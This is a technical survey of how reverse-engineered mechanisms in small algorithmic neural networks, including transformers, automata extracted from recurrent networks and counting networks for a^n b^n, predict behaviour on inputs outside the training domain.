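# Predicting how algorithmic neural networks behave outside their training domain from their reverse-engineered mechanisms

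## Extending a mechanism beyond the training domain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the right answers. For some tasks, such as adding two numbers or checking whether the brackets in a string balance, an exact rule determines the right answer. This target rule covers inputs of every size, but the examples come from a bounded set called the training domain, such as all strings of up to 15 symbols. An input that is larger than those in the training domain, or of a kind left out of training, is an out-of-domain input.

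Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what procedure a trained network runs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behavior. They count among its forerunners 1990s work that extracted finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) from small networks. A mechanistic account describes the procedure, based on the network's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), or its responses when someone alters a part. For a small network and an exact task, the account can be short enough to carry out by hand. Researchers can then apply it to inputs larger than any in training and check whether the network produces the same outputs.

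### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and after each symbol it computes a new state from the old one and that symbol. It uses the same weights at every step, however long the input is.

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) presents recurrent networks small enough to describe in full. In one task, the network has to predict each next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's. No training string had n above 22. One unit of the resulting network is a counter. At each step it adds 2 to its previous value if the symbol is an a, and subtracts 1 whatever the symbol is, so each a raises the count by one and each b lowers it by one. When the count returns to zero, the network's outputs for a and b both drop to zero or below. The output for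 "end of string" is a constant of about 3 in 10 million, which is negligible until it becomes the only positive output. A final step rescales the outputs to sum to one, which gives the end symbol all the probability.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in all the symbols together. Each symbol becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a fixed number of layers. In a typical layer, attention heads first move information between positions, and then a further calculation transforms each position's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors. For each position, an attention head assigns a score s to every position it can draw on, converts the scores into weights by dividing each exp(s) by the sum of all the exp(s) values, and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. These weights form the head's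 attention pattern. Since a weighted mixture doesn't depend on the order of its parts, the transformer also needs a position encoding, which gives each symbol's place in the sequence.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Average accuracy was 99.92%. In their account, the head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 on average for each increase of one, so a 50 gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of a 49. The head then copies what it attends to into the output, so the model outputs the largest number. They also ran an ablation, which removes or neutralizes part of a model to see what depends on it. Setting the position-dependent part of the scores to zero left accuracy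 unchanged, which indicates that position hardly matters.

### Rule, account and network

Inside the training domain, the target rule, the account and the network nearly coincide in this example, but they differ on longer lists. The rule "output the largest" applies to a list of any length. The account does too, but its answer can differ from the rule's. In a list with one 50 and four 49s, the 50 has a weight of 3.4 and the 49s have a combined weight of 4, so by the account the head should copy 49 more strongly than 50 and the answer should be wrong. (This is rough arithmetic, since 1.24 is an average and the copying is not perfectly even.) In a list of four numbers, there can be at most three 49s alongside the 50, so the 50 still has more weight. The network can't process the longer list because it has only four input positions.

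When a network does give an answer, researchers should check separately whether the answer is correct under the target rule and whether the mechanistic account implied that it would be.

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account implies a right answer | Account succeeds, and the network generalizes | Account fails: it missed a limit of the network |
| Account implies a wrong answer | Account fails: it missed something that works | Account succeeds: it predicted the failure |

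People tend to mistake the bottom right cell for a failure of the account. A network that breaks on long inputs lacks length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training, but the account succeeds if it implied the break. The top right cell is easy to mistake for a success of the account. Automata extracted from recurrent networks sometimes keep following the target rule after the network has stopped doing so, which makes them better at the task but worse as descriptions of the network.

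The measure of an account is therefore its fidelity, which is how often it and the network give the same output, correct or not. When only two outputs are possible, such as accept and reject, any two wrong answers are the same, so the table captures fidelity exactly. When there are many possible outputs, the table overstates fidelity because it counts any two wrong answers as a match, even if the account implies 49 and the network outputs 12.

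Another recurrent network from Lan and colleagues predicts the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets. The target rule opens a new bracket with a constant probability of 0.3, but the network does so with a probability of about 3/(7 + 2o), where o is the number of brackets currently open. With one open bracket, the probability is about 0.33, which is close to the target, but with ten it falls to about 0.11. Such deep nesting is very rare in the data, so the error has almost no effect on an ordinary test score, but a reader can derive it from the network's weights.

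### Networks with nothing outside the domain

Some networks have no behavior beyond their training domain, and for them the table has nothing to sort.

A recurrent network always has some behavior on strings longer than its training strings, because its update needs only a state and a symbol and can run for as long as symbols keep coming. Correct behavior is much harder to get. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) states that no network trained this way was known to have performed well on strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings in languages like the a's and b's above. Lan and colleagues had instead used a genetic algorithm that selected networks for small size as well as accuracy.

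Whether a transformer's mechanism extends to inputs longer than those in training depends on the position encoding. A common choice is a table of learned vectors, one per position. In the most restrictive case, which *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) describes, the table has no vectors beyond some maximum position. If the table has spare rows, the network will run on longer inputs, but those rows are untrained, a drawback that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out.

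Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) explain in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that if training inputs never exceed 16 symbols, the training error does not depend on the vector for the 20th position, so gradient descent never fits that vector to the task. It keeps its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero. The network still produces outputs at length 20, but they rely on vectors that encode nothing about the task. Singh and colleagues trained a single attention head to copy the second-to-last symbol of strings of 8 to 16 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 20. Accuracy was perfect at the trained lengths but about 7% at longer ones, where guessing gives 5%. Stretching the trained part of the position table over the longer input, or reusing its last row, did not help.

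Computing the position vectors with a fixed formula avoids the untrained rows. The original transformer design used a formula built from sine and cosine waves, which gives a vector for every position. The later layers, however, are still trained only on vectors from positions within the training length. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) found that language models with this encoding could not extrapolate more than a few dozen tokens (words or pieces of words) past that length.

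The clearest case of a network with no outside is also one of the best-understood networks there is. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. The network learned from 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and came to answer nearly all the others correctly. Its procedure is trigonometric:

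1. A table converts each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w of the form 2πk/113. The network relies on five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The middle of the network combines the values for a and b into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using the identities taught in school, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Each candidate answer c gets a score made up of the terms cos(w(a+b−c)). Every term reaches its maximum when c equals a+b modulo 113. At other values of c the five waves largely cancel.

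The evidence for this account is strong. Scores of the form in step 3 explain 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing the five frequencies cuts performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improves it.

The trigonometric account predicts nothing about this network on numbers above 112, because the network has input symbols only for the numbers from 0 to 112. The formula itself does extend to larger numbers. At 113 each wave has made a whole number of turns, so 113 should act exactly like 0, as the target rule requires. But the network looks up the values of the cosines and sines in a table with one row per symbol, rather than computing them from the number. If someone added a 114th row, the network's behavior on it would depend on the values they put there. The 70% of pairs held back from training do test the network on new inputs, but those inputs lie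 within the training domain.

### Four kinds of evidence

If a network can take inputs from outside its training domain, four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a mechanistic explanation of the network still holds for those inputs, and some are more trustworthy than others.

A forecast states what a network will do on given inputs before anyone runs it on them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability should be held to this standard, as other sciences are, because a prediction that could turn out wrong tests understanding in a way that a summary of past behavior cannot. A forecast is more useful when it is hard to get right by luck. Predicting that a network will get worse on longer inputs is easy, since many networks do. It is hard to guess which inputs of a given length will fail and what wrong answer the network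 will give.

An after-the-fact explanation accounts for behavior that researchers have already observed. Singh and colleagues' argument about untrained position vectors is an example, since the collapse it explains was already well known. It is a good explanation, and it would have predicted the collapse if anyone had made it beforehand. In general, though, a researcher who knows the result can adjust an explanation until it fits, and readers seldom learn how many earlier versions there were.

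A proof from a network's weights can cover inputs of any length. Lan and colleagues trace their counter through a string of n a's followed by n b's. It holds k after k a's, and n − k after k of the b's. They use this to prove that the predicted probabilities are correct to within one part in a million for every n, although training stopped at n = 22. No finite test could establish that, but the proof requires a very simple network. Gross and colleagues tried to prove the accuracy of networks that find the largest number in a list. The more a proof relied on their account of the mechanism instead of brute computation, the less accuracy it could guarantee. A proof that checked the main parts of the network separately guaranteed 95% accuracy, and a shorter one that used more of the account guaranteed 70%. The account left only small parts of the network unexplained, but a proof has to assume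 that these combine in the worst possible way.

The last kind of evidence is a correlation across many networks, which does not fully describe any single network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that fitted two different rules equally well. A network's attention patterns on strings like those in training tended to indicate which rule it would follow on strings where the rules disagree. Such a correlation supports a probabilistic prediction about another network from the same population, but it does not show whether the attention pattern helps produce the behavior.

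### Why agreement inside the domain is not enough

An account that matches a network on its training domain may still be wrong beyond it, because any number of procedures agree on a finite set of inputs and differ elsewhere. Checking every input, which is possible for small domains, does not solve this problem. Gross and colleagues ran their networks on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. That leaves no doubt about how the networks behave on those lists, but it cannot show which procedure they would follow on other inputs.

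Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about translation into Spanish, where the word for a doctor must be masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a unit that is active exactly when the output is masculine. The unit may detect doctors or men, and the researcher cannot determine which from the training data. Its activity would differ between the two interpretations only on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

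The usual measures of an explanation's quality apply only to the inputs used to compute them. In the evaluation framework of Barez and colleagues, a part of a network is necessary for a behavior if performance drops when researchers disable it, and sufficient if performance survives when they disable everything else. Both scores are averages over a chosen set of inputs, so if that set lies within the training domain, even a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation holds outside it.

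A network can also contain mechanisms that have no noticeable effect on familiar inputs. All 270 of Li and colleagues' networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the kind of string they had trained on. On the new strings, a few of them classified by the first symbol alone. They cannot have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the shortcut early in training and then learned to suppress it, but only on the inputs they trained on. An explanation fitted to those inputs could omit the shortcut with almost no loss of fidelity on them.

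Ablations can mislead in the same way. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head to spread its weight evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the new strings changed substantially, rising in some networks and falling in others. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Testing the ablation only on familiar strings would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

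## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

Like a recurrent network, a finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a state after each symbol. It has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. A network's state can take infinitely many values, but if those values gather in a few clusters and the network moves between the clusters in a regular way, an automaton with one state per cluster can serve as a mechanistic account.

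### Reading an automaton off a network

Most experiments of this kind use the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s that Tomita proposed in 1982. Grammar 4 accepts any string that does not contain 000. The smallest automaton for it has four states. Three of them are accepting states, which record whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two 0s. The fourth is a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves, because a string that has contained 000 stays invalid whatever follows.

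Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how to recover this automaton from a network with just two state neurons, each with a value between 0 and 1:

1. Run the network on strings and record its state after each symbol. With two neurons, every state is a point in a square.
2. Group the points. Omlin and Giles cut each neuron's range into q equal intervals. With q = 3 the square has nine boxes, and each box is a candidate state of the automaton. A state accepts if the neuron that gives the network's verdict is above 0.5.
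3. Read off the transitions. Starting from the box that holds the network's initial state, feed in a 0 and a 1 and note where the network lands. Do the same from each new box until no new ones turn up. The example reaches six of the nine boxes.
4. Minimize the result by merging any states that no further input could tell apart. The six states become the four described above.

Later studies often replace the boxes in step 2 with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into K clusters, where the researcher chooses K.

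The extracted automaton accepts or rejects every string, whatever its length. Although it is extracted using short strings, it predicts what the network will do with a string of a million symbols, and anyone can check the prediction by running the network.

The procedure also simplifies the network's behavior. In Omlin and Giles' version, the first point reached in a box represents the whole box from then on. In the k-means version, if the same symbol takes the network from one cluster to several others, the researcher keeps only the most frequent transition. The automaton therefore discards small deviations in the network's state at every step, while the network carries them forward.

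### Automata that classify better than their networks

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state grammar, which they did not look at. They trained networks with 6 or 10 state neurons on its first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three of the four training runs succeeded. Extraction with different values of q gave different automata, many with over 100 states, but the same ten-state automaton came up repeatedly. They correctly guessed that this was the hidden grammar. This automaton classifies strings of any length without error, whereas the networks all made some errors on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually on less than 1% of them.

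Giles and colleagues found that most of their trained networks did worse on unseen strings than the automata extracted from them. The extracted automata are therefore useful for learning a grammar from examples, but whenever the automaton is right about a string and the network is wrong, the automaton has failed to predict the network's behavior.

We can estimate how often such predictions fail from the 1996 paper by Omlin and Giles. They trained 25 networks with eight state neurons on 1,000 strings from another ten-state grammar, starting with the shortest, so the strings were at most about ten symbols long. From each network they extracted automata with q from 2 to 10 and kept those that classified all the training strings correctly. The table gives the average error rates, measured against the target rule.

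| Test strings | Networks | Smallest automaton | Larger automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

With only two possible answers, an automaton and a network disagree on a string exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so an automaton that is nearly perfect at the task fails to reproduce almost all of the network's errors. At 1,000 symbols, the smallest automata must therefore disagree with their networks on between 4.57% and 4.61% of strings, so their fidelity is about 95.4%. On strings of up to 15 symbols, it is about 99.2%.

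Omlin and Giles recommend choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training strings because, they argue, larger ones tend to overfit. This is sound advice for recovering the grammar, which was their aim, but it may be wrong for predicting the network. The larger automata have an error rate of 4.41% on the longest strings, close to the networks' 4.59%, and some of their extra states might reflect real irregularities in the networks. But the errors could fall on different strings, so the automata and networks could agree on anywhere from 91% to 99.8% of them. Only a string-by-string comparison could narrow that range.

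### The Tomita grammars at 200 symbols

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran the most systematic test on longer strings, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Recurrent Neural Network Rule Extraction*. They trained networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, then tested both the networks and the extracted automata on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols. The networks were second-order, meaning that each new state depends on products of the old state and the current symbol. In effect, the network has a separate set of weights for each symbol, much as an automaton's transition table has a separate column for each symbol.

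Wang and colleagues repeated the test at several points in training. These are the scores late in training for six of the grammars:

| Grammar | Valid strings | Network | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | Below 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
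| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On grammars 5, 6 and 7, the automaton and the network both score perfectly, so they agree on all 100,000 strings, which are more than 13 times as long as the longest training string. On grammar 4, the automaton scores 1.0 from epoch 40 onward (an epoch is one pass through the training strings), while the network never scores above 0.01.

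The meaning of the low scores is less clear. The original caption calls them classification errors, which can't be right, since they rise to 1.0 as training succeeds. Wang and colleagues do not name the metric, but it is probably the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of accepted strings that are valid, and recall is the share of valid strings that are accepted. An automaton that accepts every string has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of strings that are valid. At 200 symbols that share is a half for grammar 5 and a third for grammar 6, which gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.5. The failed automata that Wang and colleagues extracted early in training on these two grammars have exactly these scores.

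If the metric is F1, a score near zero shows that the network and the perfect automaton disagree on some strings, but gives almost no information about how often. Valid strings are very rare on grammar 4, since only about one in 17 million random 200-symbol strings contains no 000. Suppose that one test string in 500 is valid. A network that accepts every string then scores 0.004 and agrees with the perfect automaton on 0.2% of the test strings. A network that rejects every invalid string but accepts only one valid string in 500 also scores 0.004, yet it agrees with the automaton on 99.8% of them.

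An earlier draft of the paper gives raw error counts for strings of 200 symbols, which show a tiny gap between the network and the automaton on grammar 4. From epoch 15 on, the network misclassified between 2 and 279 strings, depending on the epoch, while the automaton misclassified none. These counts come from a different set of training runs, so we can't determine from them how the later network failed.

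It is also hard to predict which grammars will cause trouble. On grammars 1, 2, 4 and 7, a string that breaks the rule can never become valid again, so the network has to keep rejecting it for up to 200 symbols. The network for grammar 7 still scores 1.0, so this requirement, though a plausible weak point, does not reliably predict failure.

An extracted automaton can misclassify short strings that its network gets right, yet be more accurate than the network on long ones. Wang and colleagues trained two networks, with nine neurons each, on grammars 3 and 4. Both networks were perfect on short test strings, but the automata extracted from them were right on only 93% and 98%. As string length rose to 200, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer, probably because longer random strings nearly always break the rule and even a slightly wrong automaton rejects most of them. High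 accuracy on long strings is therefore weak evidence that an automaton describes its network, or even that it encodes the right grammar.

### Measuring fidelity directly

In a later paper, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, the same group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measured fidelity itself. When a network and its automaton are both perfect on a test set, their fidelity on it is trivially 1, so the group flipped the labels of four training strings so that the networks might learn something slightly wrong. Fidelity on ordinary short test strings was mostly 0.89 or higher. For one type of network, which multiplies the contributions of the input and the old state, it fell to 0.69 on grammar 4 and 0.40 on grammar 7, even though the network itself was about 99% accurate. These figures come from a single trial with K = 20, and a larger K improved the match.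 A poor choice of K can therefore make the automaton a poor description of the network even on short strings.

They also took 200-symbol strings that a network classified correctly and inserted, deleted or changed one symbol, keeping only edits that left the correct answer unchanged. For second-order networks they found no edit that caused an error. An Elman network, a simpler design that adds the input and the old state instead of multiplying them, did very badly on grammar 3, which requires every odd run of 1s to be followed by an even run of 0s. For about 96% of the valid strings, some single edit produced another valid string that the network rejected. Each string has several hundred such neighbors, so the overall error rate could still be low, but an automaton for grammar 3 would mispredict this network on some string one edit away from almost any valid string of that length.

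### Drift between states

The usual explanation for these divergences is that the network's state drifts, which the automaton's discrete states cannot do. After each symbol, the network's state is never exactly at the center of a cluster. If later steps shrink the deviation, the network can keep matching the automaton indefinitely. If they enlarge it, the state eventually moves into another cluster or the space between clusters.

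Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, work out when drift can be ruled out. Instead of training a network, they set its weights by hand to copy a given automaton. There is one neuron for each of the automaton's n states, plus one for the verdict. At any moment, the neuron for the current state should be near 1 and the others near 0. All the important weights are +H or −H, where H is a single number called the rule strength. If the automaton goes from state j to state i on some symbol, then neuron j excites neuron i with weight +H when that symbol arrives. Neuron j also switches itself off with weight −H, unless the automaton stays in state j. Every neuron has a constant input of −H/2, so it stays off without enough excitation. A neuron that receives a total signal of Hx from the others then takes the value

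h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(H(1 − 2x)/2)).

Whether the network remembers its state depends on what happens when this function is applied repeatedly. If H is 4 or less, repeated application takes every starting value to 0.5, halfway between on and off. This loss can be too slow to notice in training. With H = 3.8, a neuron that starts at 1 and receives only its own value as input is still at about 0.6 after 15 symbols, which counts as on. After 200 symbols it is within 0.00001 of 0.5, and a tiny stray input can push it to either side.

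If H is above 4, there are two stable fixed points. For H = 8 they are about 0.02 and 0.98. Values below 0.5 move toward the lower point and values above 0.5 move toward the upper one, so each step corrects small errors from the step before.

Neurons that are off still output a small positive value, the lower resting point. In the worst case, a neuron that should stay off receives this signal from all n neurons at once. To keep the total from outweighing the constant input of −H/2, n times the lower resting point must stay below about a half. For H = 8, that allows around two dozen states. The lower resting point shrinks exponentially as H grows, so a modest increase in H allows a much larger automaton. Omlin and Giles prove that for any finite automaton there is a large enough H at which the network and the automaton accept exactly the same strings, whatever their length.

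They tested the construction on a random automaton with 100 states, using 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols. The network made many errors at low H and none when H was above 6.3. The proof, which assumes the worst case throughout, guarantees perfect agreement only when H is at least 10.4.

A reader can verify from the weights that these networks follow their automata on every input. But the theorem shows only that such networks exist, and Omlin and Giles say explicitly that they do not claim training will find one.

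For trained networks, drift is an after-the-fact explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. In its favor, Omlin and Giles report in their 1996 paper that two other groups built networks whose states are pulled back to a fixed set of values, and that these networks generalized better. But if small errors kept accumulating, networks should do far worse at 1,000 symbols than at 100, and the table above shows nearly the same error rate at both lengths (4.61% and 4.59%). For networks trained on only 300 strings, the error rate is much higher, but it is also about the same at both lengths (26%). Perhaps the states drift at first and then settle into a stable but slightly wrong pattern within the first 100 symbols. If so, an automaton extracted from states recorded on long strings might predict the network better than one extracted from short strings.

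### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) raised a more basic objection. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, a recurrent network may be so sensitive to its starting state that two nearly identical states end up far apart after a few more symbols. A single cluster could then contain states that lead to different clusters on the same input, so the extracted machine would seem to move at random even though the network is deterministic. An automaton made by forcing these transitions into a deterministic table would be an artifact of where the observer drew the cluster boundaries.

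Wang and colleagues answered by training ten second-order networks on each grammar, with random starting states. They extracted an automaton from each network with every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per grammar. On average, 75% of the extractions gave the correct automaton, with rates from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1. Most failures came from small values of K, and the starting state hardly mattered when K was large enough. Some failures were inevitable because the training strings had a minimum length, and the extracted automata have extra states to enforce it. Grammar 3 therefore needs six states instead of five, so no extraction with K below six could succeed.

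This reply answers part of the objection. If the automata were only artifacts of the boundaries, ten different networks and many different clusterings would be very unlikely to yield the same correct one. But the experiment counts an extraction as a success when the automaton matches the grammar, whether or not it matches the network. A network whose states separate cleanly for 15 symbols and then slowly diverge would pass this test, and Kolen's objection would still apply to it on long strings.

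Whether extraction works also depends on the type of network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the same k-means procedure to LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used designs with gates that control what the network keeps in its state. All the networks classified their training strings perfectly, but on grammars 5 and 6 no extraction from an LSTM or a GRU produced the correct automaton. Wang and colleagues suggest that states that play the same role in these networks may not lie close together, so k-means, which groups points by distance, cannot group them correctly.

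### Extraction by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) avoid having to fix the clusters in advance in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher. L* queries the teacher about whether a given string is valid and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

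Here the network acts as the teacher. Answering the first kind of question only requires running the network on the string. To answer the second kind, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's state space into regions, very coarsely at first, and read off a rough automaton from them. They then step through the rough automaton and L*'s proposal in parallel until the two conflict, and run the network on the strings involved. If the network's output differs from the proposal's, L* receives a counterexample and revises its proposal. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions and restart the comparison.

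This partly answers Kolen's objection. Every state in the final automaton was added because an actual string required it, so careless boundaries cannot create spurious states. The automaton may still lack states it needs, because the process stops when the proposal and the rough automaton agree, and both may be wrong about the network.

The method recovered the correct automaton from a GRU for all seven Tomita grammars, in under two seconds each. The failures on grammars 5 and 6 therefore seem to be due to k-means rather than to the GRU. The automaton for grammar 6 was more accurate than its GRU, which classified 99.94% of the validation strings correctly.

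The more important test was how well automata matched their networks on long strings. Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs with 50, 100 or 500 state neurons on nine random ten-state languages with a three-letter alphabet. They then compared each network with its extracted automaton on 1,000 random strings at each of four lengths, 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 symbols. Average agreement was at least 99.8% at every length and did not decline at the longest. The validation strings had at most 28 symbols, so 1,000 was almost certainly far outside the training domain. Because the automata were compared with the networks' answers rather than the correct ones, this is direct evidence that an extracted automaton can predict a trained network on much longer inputs.

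Testing on random strings can miss errors, though, as another of their experiments shows. They trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The extraction soon found that the network accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The three accepted strings are no longer than ordinary addresses but are unusual in kind, and strings like them may have been very rare or missing in training, because the invalid training strings were valid addresses with a few random changes.

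In this case, the method exposed the network's errors without producing a usable account of it. The last complete proposal before the extraction ran out of time had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues found such cases annoyingly common. When a network has learned a tangled approximation of the target rule, there may be no small automaton to find. The errors were found through disagreements between the automaton and the network, which drew attention to strings that nobody would have thought to try, so they were not forecast in the usual sense.

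A similar search exposed an error in a GRU trained on balanced brackets with other letters mixed in. The network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings, which had up to 11 levels of nesting. L* first proposed an automaton that could handle only shallow nesting. Each counterexample then added one more level, up to a depth of eight, when the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. When Weiss and colleagues used random sampling instead, the automaton reached only two levels and they did not find the error.

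Before the error turned up, this extraction was adding states one nesting level at a time, and it could have continued indefinitely. A finite automaton needs at least one state for each level of nesting, so any automaton extracted from a bracket network must fail beyond some depth, whether or not the network does. An account that covers every depth needs something that can grow without limit, such as a counter.

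## Counting in recurrent networks and where it breaks down

The standard test of counting is the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of all strings of n a's followed by n b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). As with nested brackets, a finite automaton can recognize it only up to some fixed n.

In most of these experiments, the network has to predict the next symbol at each step. The number of a's is unpredictable, but once the b's begin, the rest of the string is determined. The network should predict b until there are as many b's as a's, and then predict the end. If it miscounts, it predicts the end too early or too late. A good mechanistic account of a counter should therefore imply the value of n at which the network first fails and the direction of the error.

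### Winding up and unwinding

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 recurrent networks, each with two units in its state, on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n from 1 to 11. After two million training symbols, four networks had generalized to n = 12 and one reached n = 18. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find a unit whose value changed steadily with each a. They compared the process to winding up a spring during the a's and letting it unwind during the b's.

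With two units, the state is again a point in a square. The mechanism depends on fixed points, which are states that a given symbol leaves unchanged:

1. Each a moves the state closer to one fixed point, usually jumping from one side of it to the other. The remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor, so it records how many a's there have been.
2. The first b moves the state close to a second fixed point. The fewer a's there were, the farther from this point the state lands.
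3. Each further b moves the state away from the second fixed point, again by a roughly constant factor.
4. When the state crosses a certain line in the square, the output switches from predicting b to predicting the end of the string.

The two factors are eigenvalues of the network's update near the fixed points. Call them A for the a's and B for the b's (a negative value means that the state jumps from side to side). If the state starts at a distance d, then after n a's and n b's the distance is about

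d × |A × B|ⁿ.

If A × B equals 1, the final distance is the same for every n, so one line can mark the end of every string. If the product is above 1, the distance grows too large on long strings and the network predicts the end too early; if it is below 1, the network predicts the end too late.

Paul Rodriguez measured these rates in the technical report *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995). He trained networks 1 and 2 below on strings with n up to 11. Networks 3 and 4 learned the same task with somewhat different settings, and network 4 came from Janet Wiles.

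| Network | Correct up to n | Rate for a's (A) | Rate for b's (B) | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two networks that count furthest have contraction and expansion rates whose product is close to 1. Rodriguez based his first criterion for success on this result: the two rates should be reciprocals.

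The fixed point for the b's repels the state in one direction and attracts it along another. His second criterion is that the fixed point for the a's should lie on the line of attraction. If it lies off that line, the b's amplify the offset along with the distance that encodes n. In long strings, that distance has become tiny by the time the b's begin, so the offset swamps it.

The products also give a rough idea of when the better networks should fail. A count should start to go wrong when the distance is off by about one b. In network 2, one b changes the distance by a factor of 1.455, and by n = 16 the distance is off by a factor of about 1.66 (the unrounded product, 1.032, to the power 16), which is a little more than one b. In network 4, the distance has shrunk to 0.58 of what it should be by n = 25, also a little more than one b. These estimates fit the lengths in the table.

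The same calculation fails for the other two networks. At the longest lengths they count correctly, the formula implies that the distance has shrunk to less than a thousandth of what it should be, so they should have lost count almost immediately. The formula holds only near the fixed points, and short strings don't bring the state very close to them. Network 1 has no repelling fixed point, so Rodriguez used the state that changed least instead. The product therefore separates good counters from bad ones but gives no useful estimate of how far a bad one will count correctly.

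Rodriguez stated both criteria after he knew how far each of his four networks could count. With so few networks, many other properties could also have separated the two that succeeded from the two that failed.

Later networks fit the first criterion too. Wiles, Blair and Bodén's *Representation Beyond Finite States* describes one for aⁿbⁿ with rates of −0.775 and −1.36, a product of 1.05. It also analyzes networks for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. During the b's, the state of these networks expands in one direction to count the b's against the a's and contracts in another to prepare for the c's. In one such network, the paired rates are −0.725 with −1.42 and −0.762 with −1.34, so both products are within 3% of 1. Across many runs, the paired rates were approximately reciprocal. This is much stronger evidence for the mechanism than the original four networks provide, though it doesn't test whether the mechanism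 can predict the length at which a given network will fail.

### Limits of a shrinking distance

Even with perfectly matched rates, this kind of counter has a limit, because the distance that records the count shrinks with every a and a computer stores numbers to a finite precision. In network 2, 50 a's shrink the distance by a factor of about 30 million. In standard single-precision arithmetic, what remains is smaller than the gap between neighboring numbers, so the 51st a makes no reliable difference. Wiles and colleagues note that a finely tuned network of this type could handle strings of any length, but only with unlimited precision. Random noise would lower the limit further.

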